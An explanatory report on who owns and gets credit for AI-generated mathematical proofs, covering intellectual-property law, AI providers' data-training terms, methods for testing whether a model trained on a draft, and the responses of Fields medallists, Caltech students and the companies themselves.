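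Mathlib's contributors let anyone reuse their code under the Apache licence, as long as they keep the copyright notices. A model could reproduce a passage of the code without the notices. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, users accept that Codex output may be subject to other people's licences. Sena Evren, who writes a newsletter on law and AI, explains that some licences are stricter. Under the GPL, for example, anyone who distributes software derived from the licensed code must release their own source code on the same terms, even if they didn't know where the code came from.

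### Patents need an application

Patents can protect ideas, but not abstract mathematics. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on a way of converting numbers into binary because the patent would in effect have covered the algorithm itself. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the court added that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make the idea patentable. The European Patent Convention and the UK's Patents Act both exclude mathematical methods "as such".

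Those last two words allow patents on technical applications. RSA encryption, for instance, relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the 18th century. Nobody could have patented the theorem, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a US patent on the encryption method from 1983 to 2000.

An AI-generated algorithm could lead to a patent of this kind if a person qualifies as the inventor. Courts in the US and the UK have refused to accept an AI system as an inventor. An inventor who posts a preprint has a year from then to apply in the US, but in Europe generally has to apply before posting it.

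### The human author

The leading US case on AI and copyright is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture, listing his AI system as the only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. As Evren points out, Thaler claimed no human contribution, and no court had yet applied the ruling to code from an AI coding tool.

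The Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025) that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over AI output to be its author. People can still own what they write themselves and their creative changes to AI output. The Office had already applied this approach to the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, registering the human-written text but not the AI-generated images.

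It is unclear how much direction a person must give an AI to hold copyright in the result. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, an artist is trying to register the copyright in a picture he made with more than 600 prompts and then edited by hand. The case was undecided when Evren wrote about it in 2026.

This approach would probably protect the roughly 20,000 lines of Lean that people wrote for sphere packing before the project used Gauss, but not the lines that Gauss wrote and nobody changed. Levent Alpöge has a weaker claim to his 17 million lines, because his plan for proving the Riemann hypothesis consisted of mathematical ideas, which copyright doesn't cover. Unless he also made creative choices about how to write the code, anyone in the US can probably copy most of it.

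UK law may give a different answer. If a work has no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it as the author. That could be the mathematician who ran the agent. The rule is hard to reconcile with the modern test of originality, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. The government consulted on abolishing the rule in 2024. EU-wide law uses the same test but has no special rule for computer-generated works.

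An employer may also own the proof. US law gives employers the copyright in what employees write as part of their jobs, whether or not they use AI. Many universities let academics keep the rights to their papers, but their policies on software can differ, and a Lean proof is both scholarly writing and software. Evren adds that some employment contracts also claim anything made with tools that the employer pays for.

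### Keeping a lemma secret

Trade secret law can protect an unpublished idea. In the US, the idea must have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. A lemma that makes a company's scheduling software faster could qualify, but one that is useful only for proving another theorem is a harder case because its value is mostly academic.

The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets also requires commercial value, but under its preamble this can include harm to someone's "scientific and technical potential". The older English claim for breach of confidence doesn't require commercial value. It applies when someone misuses information they received in confidence. None of these laws stops another person from finding the same lemma independently.

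Sharing a secret with a service provider doesn't automatically end its protection, since businesses store secrets on other companies' servers all the time. But the US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a secret loses protection when its owner discloses it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Protection therefore depends partly on whether the provider's contract imposes that duty. Google, for instance, asks users in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see or Google to use. A professor who enters a lemma anyway would struggle to show that she took reasonable measures to protect it.

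Business customers can get a much better promise. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* required the company to treat customers' inputs and outputs as confidential, but this duty didn't cover information OpenAI had developed independently. If a model later produced a customer's lemma, OpenAI could say the model had found it independently, and the customer would need evidence from inside the company to show otherwise.

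### What the contracts allow

None of the three large providers claims to own what its model writes for a user. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users keep their rights in what they type, and the company transfers to them its rights in the output, "if any". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* contain a similar transfer. The words "if any" matter because a company can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. The transfer covers only a user's own output, so if two mathematicians ask for a proof of the same lemma and receive almost identical text, neither gets rights over the other's copy.

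OpenAI forbids users to claim that a human wrote ChatGPT's output, so a mathematician who publishes its proof as entirely their own work breaks a contract as well as an academic norm. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit using their products to develop competing models, so a research group that trains its own theorem prover on proofs from Codex or Claude could violate those terms.

Whether a company may train its models on a conversation depends mostly on the type of account. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but it trains on content from business products and its API, the interface for programmers, only if the customer opts in. Anthropic makes the same division. Its consumer terms, which also cover Claude Code on personal plans, were still in force on 21 October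 2026, according to *Anthropic Consumer Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* describes a contract that bars Anthropic from training on business customers' content, though a customer can waive this under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of personal terms | 1 January 2026; US privacy policy 10 September 2026 | 8 October 2025 | Gemini privacy notice 29 June 2026 |
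| Who owns the output | The user, as far as the law allows | The user, if the user complies with the terms | Google doesn't claim it, under its general terms of May 2024 |
| Training on personal conversations | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| How to opt out | Privacy portal or data controls; Codex has a separate setting for full environments | Account settings | Turn off "Keep Activity" or use temporary chats |
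| What the company may still train on | Conversations the user rates | Conversations the user rates, or that the company flags for safety review | Feedback and up to 24 hours of related chats |
| De-identified data | May be used for research and to improve services; can outlast deletion | No separate rule in the training clause | Settings don't stop Google making anonymized data from chats |
| Business accounts | No training unless the customer opts in; contract of 1 January 2026 | No training unless the customer opts in; contract of 17 June 2025 | Work and school accounts may have different terms |
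| Source | OpenAI | Anthropic, ConductAtlas | Google, except for ownership |

In October, OpenAI's business contract still carried its January date, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Universities can buy a separate product, ChatGPT Edu. When OpenAI launched it in 2024, the company said it did not train on users' conversations.

The same person can have several of these accounts, and OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* explains that the one they sign in with determines which contract applies. Using a university email address doesn't by itself make a professor's account a business account, though OpenAI may move it into the university's account after giving notice. An administrator could then read what the professor types.

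### Limits of opting out

Once a user opts out, OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations, but it doesn't promise to remove older ones from its training data. Even after the user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks the thumbs-up button in it. A professor who gives a thumbs-up to an answer that fixed her lemma could therefore let OpenAI train on the lemma.

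A company may keep data from a conversation after the user deletes it. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, except for data it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Google can keep chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years. Data Leverage's *The Coding Agent Data Deal* found no major coding agent that let consumers delete an individual transcript from the company's servers. Consumers could only delete their account, or turn off training and wait for the storage period to end.

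Companies also change their rules. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that Anthropic used to train on personal conversations only if users agreed, but switched in September 2025 to training on them unless users opt out. Le Fil IA's *OpenAI prévoit d'entraîner ses modèles sur les données des sessions de cybersécurité* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI planned to train on sessions in its cybersecurity service from 29 November, even for users who had turned training off. After criticism, OpenAI promised a separate way to opt out.

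One coauthor's settings don't protect a shared draft. If only one of two coauthors has opted out, the other can still paste the whole draft into a personal account. OpenAI and Anthropic both require users to have the rights needed to submit their inputs, but neither company can easily check whether a coauthor agreed.

### How a conversation can reach a later model

Suppose a company selects a conversation for training. It first tries to remove names, email addresses and other personal details. The model can learn from the rest without storing it word for word. For example, it might become more likely to try a certain lemma on a similar problem.

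Less directly, staff could also turn a conversation into a practice problem, a reviewer could use it to write a better answer, or a model could generate new training examples from it. Each of these could preserve the idea without keeping any of the original sentences.

De-identifying a conversation leaves its mathematical ideas in place but removes the information needed to credit the person who wrote them. For example, someone could suggest counting positive eigenvalues, as Claude did in its August proof, in a single sentence that reveals nothing about who wrote it.

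OpenAI's *US privacy policy* lets the company use de-identified information for research and to improve its services. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify this information, except where the law requires. This promise is good for privacy, but it makes it harder to tell a mathematician whether the company trained on her conversations. Users can opt out of training on their content, but the passage on de-identified information doesn't mention an opt-out, so it is unclear how far the opt-out applies to such data.

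How much a conversation matters depends partly on how many attempts the model later makes. Suppose a model tries the right lemma in one attempt out of 1,000, and training on a professor's conversation raises this to one in 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance of trying the lemma at least once in 100 attempts rises from about 10% to 63%. With 10,000 attempts, the chance would have been above 99.99% even without her conversation. But if the model would otherwise try an idea only once in a billion attempts, the conversation could be decisive even in a huge search.

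### Testing whether a text had an effect

The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the conversation and compare the results, but this would cost far too much for a large model. Training also involves randomness, so a single comparison might show a difference that the conversation didn't cause.

Membership inference takes much less computation. It tests whether a text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several such methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat random guessing in most settings. One reason was that the models had been trained on each text only a few times, among an enormous number of others, as would normally be true of a private chat.

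In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried a stronger method that trains many comparison models. In practical settings, when given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method identified the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is far too unreliable to support an accusation against a company.

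A mathematician can prepare a better test of whether a model was trained on a draft by adding a random number to the draft before uploading it. Later, a tester compares the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to 999 other random numbers in the same place. If the model has never seen the draft, the real number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommend this kind of test in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* because testers can calculate its false-alarm rate.

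A negative result would be weak evidence that the company didn't train on the draft, since a model may not memorize a number it has seen once, and a filter may have removed the number. A positive result would show that the company trained on the draft, but not that the lemma helped with a particular proof.

Influence functions estimate which training texts most affected a given output, without retraining the model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that a text's estimated influence fell almost to zero when the order of its key phrases was reversed. Mathematicians often reorder statements, for instance by writing "B holds whenever A does" instead of "if A, then B", so the method could miss a lemma that did affect the output. It also requires the model's parameters and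 training data, which outsiders don't have.

### Records for an audit

Since these tests are weak, a company's own records would be better evidence. An auditor would need:

- the accounts and plans the mathematician used, with the dates of any change to the training settings,
- the conversations, including any that the user rated,
- a record of which conversations entered each training set, and of any summaries or practice problems made from them,
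- the dates and training sets of every version of the model that worked on the proof,
- the agents' prompts, messages, searches and opened files,
- a log of every employee who looked at the mathematician's data.

The mathematician would have to supply dated drafts, so that an independent specialist could check when she had the idea. The specialist could examine the drafts and the company's records in confidence, so nobody would have to publish other users' chats or the mathematician's unfinished work.

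Such an audit could clear a company more easily than it could show that the conversation influenced the proof. If neither the conversation nor anything derived from it entered a training set, and nobody passed it to the agents or staff, it can't have influenced the proof. Even if the conversation did enter a training set, the model might have found the lemma by itself.

### A professor's lemma

In a hypothetical case, an American professor uses Codex on a personal plan that costs $20 a month. In March she types in an unpublished lemma and its proof. In June she opts out of training. In September a new OpenAI model proves a famous theorem, and the proof uses her lemma in different words.

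Copyright gives her little protection. She owns the text she typed, but the company's proof uses only the idea in it. If the proof included a page of her explanation, she would have a better claim, though OpenAI could argue that its terms allowed it to train on the page. She can't patent an abstract lemma. A trade secret claim would probably fail too, since she gave the lemma to a company whose terms allowed it to use what she typed.

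US law also doesn't give the professor a general right to credit. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to let a company use trademark law to demand credit for the ideas and content in another company's product. So the professor could have no grounds to sue even if she is right that the lemma was hers first.

Her contract with OpenAI allowed it to train on the March conversation, and her choice in June came too late to withdraw that conversation. Her position would be stronger if an employee had read it and pasted the lemma into the agents' prompts. The terms let OpenAI use content to "develop, and improve" its services, and it isn't obvious that this includes using a customer's lemma to prove a theorem. OpenAI could cite its privacy policy, which also mentions research, but the policy's example is research to develop new features, and under the terms the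 policy isn't part of the contract.

Even a successful claim under the contract might bring her very little money. Where the law allows, OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. On her plan, that is $240. Most disputes go to a private arbitrator, unless the user opted out of arbitration in time. She could ask a court to stop the misuse of her intellectual property, but she would first have to show that she owned any.

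If she had used a business account, OpenAI would have promised not to train on her work by default. If records showed that it had, she could claim a breach of contract without owning the lemma. The amount she could recover would still be limited, and without those records she would have little chance of proving the breach.

Academic norms entitle her to more than the law does, but she can't enforce them. If OpenAI knew that its model had learned the lemma from her, mathematicians would expect the company to name her, as a colleague would, even though she hadn't published it. If the model found the lemma independently, she could show her dated drafts and ask for a note saying that she had proved it earlier. Most authors would add one out of courtesy, but OpenAI could refuse, and other mathematicians could only criticize the company for refusing.

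Her position would be much better if she had posted the lemma as a preprint in March. OpenAI would then owe her a citation even if its model had learned nothing from her conversation. But everyone else working on the theorem could have used the lemma too.

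## How have mathematicians and AI companies responded?

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories included Terence Tao, Maryna Viazovska and Peter Scholze. They had discussed the matter for only about a week, and Tao regretted not having time for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration. More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians write about AI.

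The medallists' main complaint is about incentives. An AI company uses a famous open problem as a benchmark, so its job is done once a model has solved it. For mathematicians, a solution has usually been a sign that someone had new ideas, which other people then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A company can prove theorems without producing the understanding that used to come with them.

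The medallists think AI could speed up genuine study in mathematics, and they don't oppose its use. Their declaration says that mathematicians, companies and society should address the problem "urgently", but it doesn't name any practice that a company should start or stop, which probably made it easier to sign.

Tao's signature was a surprise because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). He now called the video "that infamous advertisement".

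Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but didn't sign the letter. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who, like Gowers, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at Caltech, accepted the criticism of the companies but thought it applied to mathematicians too. *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026) argues that the profession hasn't nurtured its students and ideas with the care that the medallists describe. Pachter also found it ironic that the medallists had rushed out a complaint about rushed announcements.

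### The Caltech Mathathon

An argument had already started at Caltech over a student competition. In August, Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old student, suggested that he and his friends lock themselves in a basement with AI for 40 hours and try to solve open problems. Quanta Magazine reports that they asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting an offer of about $50,000. Anthropic agreed to the full amount, and OpenAI matched it. The students planned a "Mathathon" for 100 teams, starting on 30 October.

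Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, drafted the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which called on the organisers to suspend the event. About 2,000 people, including Scholze, signed it. They expected the teams to produce "slop mathematics" that other people would have to check without pay. They also feared that the companies would take credit for the students' work, and that researchers already working on the same problems would have to abandon their projects.

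The original rules dealt with some of this. Torres reports that teams had to publish their whole process, including failed attempts, and defend their findings to judges, who would assess how well the teams understood the work. But the teams didn't have to post a paper afterwards, and 40 hours is very little time to check a proof, let alone explain it well.

Tao and Sergei Gukov, a professor at Caltech, got the organisers talking with some of the signatories. The two sides disagreed less than early reports had suggested. "Everybody involved wants to move mathematics forward," Tao told Quanta. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, proposed that the teams look for new proofs of old results. As the talks began, OpenAI abruptly withdrew its sponsorship. Anthropic and the organisers then agreed to stop working together. A non-profit led by Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets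 took over the funding and logistics.

The new plan kept the 40 hours and the AI, but moved the event to mid-November and gave some teams another two months to write up their results with mentors. One of the old proofs on the organisers' list fills a 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. Walter Feit and John Thompson show there that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which roughly means that it can be built from groups where the order of multiplication doesn't matter. A team led by Georges Gonthier checked the theorem in a proof assistant in 2012, so its truth isn't in doubt. A short proof that people could follow would still be a real advance, and nobody would lose priority because the theorem dates from 1963.

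### The call to stop working with OpenAI

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) started in the same week as the medallists' declaration and takes a harder line. Its founding announcement, *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), asks members to promise publicly that they won't work for AI companies or publish text generated by AI. Members can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work, and 654 of the 1,008 members had done so as of 21 October, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026).

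On 7 October, the day after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, AHM urged mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". It called the release "a demonstration of power" and accused the company of ignoring the central advice of its own advisory group.

A boycott can't stop OpenAI from producing proofs, and the company published six more papers in December. But it needs mathematicians to read its proofs, explain them and vouch for their importance, as nine specialists did for the unit distance result. If enough of them refused, OpenAI's announcements would be worth less. Refusing would also leave other mathematicians with more unread papers. AHM's statement is unclear about whether rewriting one of OpenAI's manuscripts counts as working with the company.

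### The case for letting AI solve the problems

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues against excluding AI from mathematical problems. He thinks the goal of mathematics is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. Researchers may find the slow way of working rewarding, but he argues that this doesn't entitle them to keep problems unsolved. He thinks anyone who wants to exclude AI from a problem should explain how doing so would benefit the public.

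Juhász asks us to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks using AI but refuse because they value what they learn from running their own experiments. Hardly anyone would accept that. People who want to reserve mathematical problems for humans therefore face a dilemma: keeping AI away from important problems delays something valuable, but it is hard to explain why the public should pay anyone to work on unimportant ones.

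He also replies to the usual objections. To those who see mathematics as an art, he says that a proof found with AI can still enrich the culture, and that people can go on valuing human proofs as they value handmade goods. To those who value famous problems as guides to research, he says that solving them has normally led to deeper questions. He also disputes the view that problems are mere proxies for theory. He says mathematicians long gave their top prizes and journal space to people who solved old problems, and that this view became popular once AI was better at solving some of them.

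Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a related point in his reply to the medallists, which Proofs and Prompts republished. He argued that mathematicians' idea of a valid proof has changed before, and that they already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments spread over thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb.

I find it hard to see a good answer to Juhász's dilemma for anyone who wants to ban AI from certain problems.

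Juhász's argument is a weaker reply to the medallists, who don't ask for a ban. A drug works on patients who know nothing about biochemistry, but a theorem in pure mathematics usually helps the public only after someone has understood it well enough to apply it. Juhász assumes that the AI produces a proof people can read, which wasn't true of the Riemann hypothesis proof when it came out. He also says he isn't excusing OpenAI's alleged failures of attribution and confidentiality, though he thinks such conduct was common long before AI. One can accept his argument and still expect companies to credit their sources and leave private drafts alone.

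### What the companies changed

OpenAI responded to the medallists by asking several mathematicians to form an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members include Gowers, Ravi Vakil and Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members accepted no limits on what they say in public beyond ordinary confidentiality.

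On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The advisory group (AGMAI) asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release the results and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, a week before the release. OpenAI followed some of them.

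| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI will continue |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository; the company is looking at alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Ten results |
| Publish the time taken and the estimated cost | Estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
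| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for 42% |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | The number attempted, about 4,000 |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, with existing non-profits deciding who gets the money | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI argued that it has to keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists. AHM was therefore right that the company had ignored AGMAI's opening request. But AGMAI also advised companies to release any significant results they already had "as soon as possible", so publishing in October was consistent with that.

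OpenAI's statement covers only how the company publishes results. It contains no new rules on the main issues in the Navier–Stokes dispute, which were training on users' drafts and contacting researchers working on the same problem.

AGMAI offers its advice to every AI company, so one can judge Anthropic and Google DeepMind by the same standard. Anthropic's August paper on the zeta function did well on disclosure because it included annotated transcripts, token counts and an account of what the human contributed. The Riemann hypothesis release in November did worse because an edition with explanations did not appear until five days after the code. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three competition problems, but it took more than a year to publish the methods in a journal, according to Scientific American. Readers can at least ask a mathematician, Carlo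 Pagano, about the company's December proof on class groups.

### Logs of prompts and agents

A provenance log records who gave each instruction and when, and what each agent did. For Navier–Stokes, a log could show when OpenAI's agents received the versions of the problem with an outside force, whether staff changed the prompts after Tristan Buckmaster's email of 3 September, and how much mathematics they supplied. It couldn't show whether the model had trained on the pair's drafts, and it wouldn't have prevented the quarrel over Levent Alpöge's authorship.

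The log of the Navier–Stokes search would be cheap to store, because at about four bytes per token its 130 billion output tokens take up roughly half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Reading them would take one person more than 700 years without a break, so an investigator would have to search the log by date or keyword. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so they need much shorter logs.

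The larger drawback is that a full log could help competitors copy a company's methods. A company could instead give a sealed copy to a third party and publish the copy's digital fingerprint, a short code that would reveal any later change to the file.

### Advance notice

Notice would have helped most with the sphere-packing project. Math, Inc. knew who was working on the formalization, and one email in the autumn of 2025 could have saved the students months of work on steps its agent had already completed.

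A few weeks' notice would also have improved OpenAI's August release. Outside specialists saw at least two of the ten papers only a day or two before publication. With more time, they would probably have caught the claim that there had been no progress for a decade, and Steven Miller could have asked for a citation beforehand.

It is less clear that advance notice would have prevented the Navier–Stokes dispute. OpenAI talked to Buckmaster before publishing, but only one day after its agents had finished, and the pair then rushed out their own papers. A fixed waiting period might have eased the tension. A company could protect its priority during that period by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its finished proof, which establishes the date without revealing the argument.

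Companies should give notice after finding a proof, not before trying. More than nine in ten of the attempts behind OpenAI's October release failed, so most warnings given before an attempt would have alarmed people needlessly. The main drawback of waiting is that a rival may publish first. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day in November, so neither is likely to wait a month unless the other does too.

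### Independent audits

Audits are best suited to disputes about private drafts. When Andreas Thom asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from his chats, he got a one-sentence denial. An auditor with access to the training records could have told him whether the training data included his chats, and could also have checked OpenAI's statements about Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Either audit might have settled the factual question within weeks, though neither would have prevented the suspicion.

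These audits would be expensive. They would need someone who understands the company's training systems and someone who knows the mathematics, and both would see confidential material. AGMAI isn't set up for this, since its members are unpaid and only give advice. A company also couldn't investigate every complaint from a user who thinks a proof looks familiar. It could reasonably require the user to provide a dated draft that shares a specific, unpublished idea with the proof.

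### Agents that universities run

A university that runs its own model doesn't have to send its researchers' drafts to an AI company. This arrangement would have removed the grounds for both Thom's suspicion and Buckmaster's questions about Codex, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from acting on a rumour.

Open software alone doesn't keep drafts private. The code for ProofCouncil and QED is public, but both have relied on OpenAI's models, so the company still receives the drafts. A private system also needs a model with downloadable weights, and Humanize, the only such entry in First Proof's October round, solved no problems. Open models can already do useful formalization work, though, as Turing Agent showed by completing three of OpenAI's missing Lean proofs.

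Universities would also have to pay for hardware and staff to run it, which is easier if they share. Freiberger reports in *New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that the Leiden Declaration calls for publicly funded computing. A business account is cheaper for researchers who need the strongest models now, but they have to trust the company's promise not to train on their work.

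### Access to unreleased models

In February, First Proof found that the best public models could prove only two of its ten statements. Outside groups that combined public models into teams proved one more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved eight between them, at least partially, with help from systems that weren't public.

Personal contacts can narrow this gap for a few people. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models, usually a few days before release, and free use of its Pro models afterwards, though it has never paid him. Sébastien Bubeck says he also considered offering OpenAI's internal model to Buckmaster and Alpöge, who might have used it to extend their own method to the Navier–Stokes equations.

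OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind the October results. This would let others check what the model can do, but they would still have to pay to run it. At $25 per million output tokens, $300 buys 12 million tokens, and OpenAI's agents used about 11,000 times that many on Navier–Stokes.
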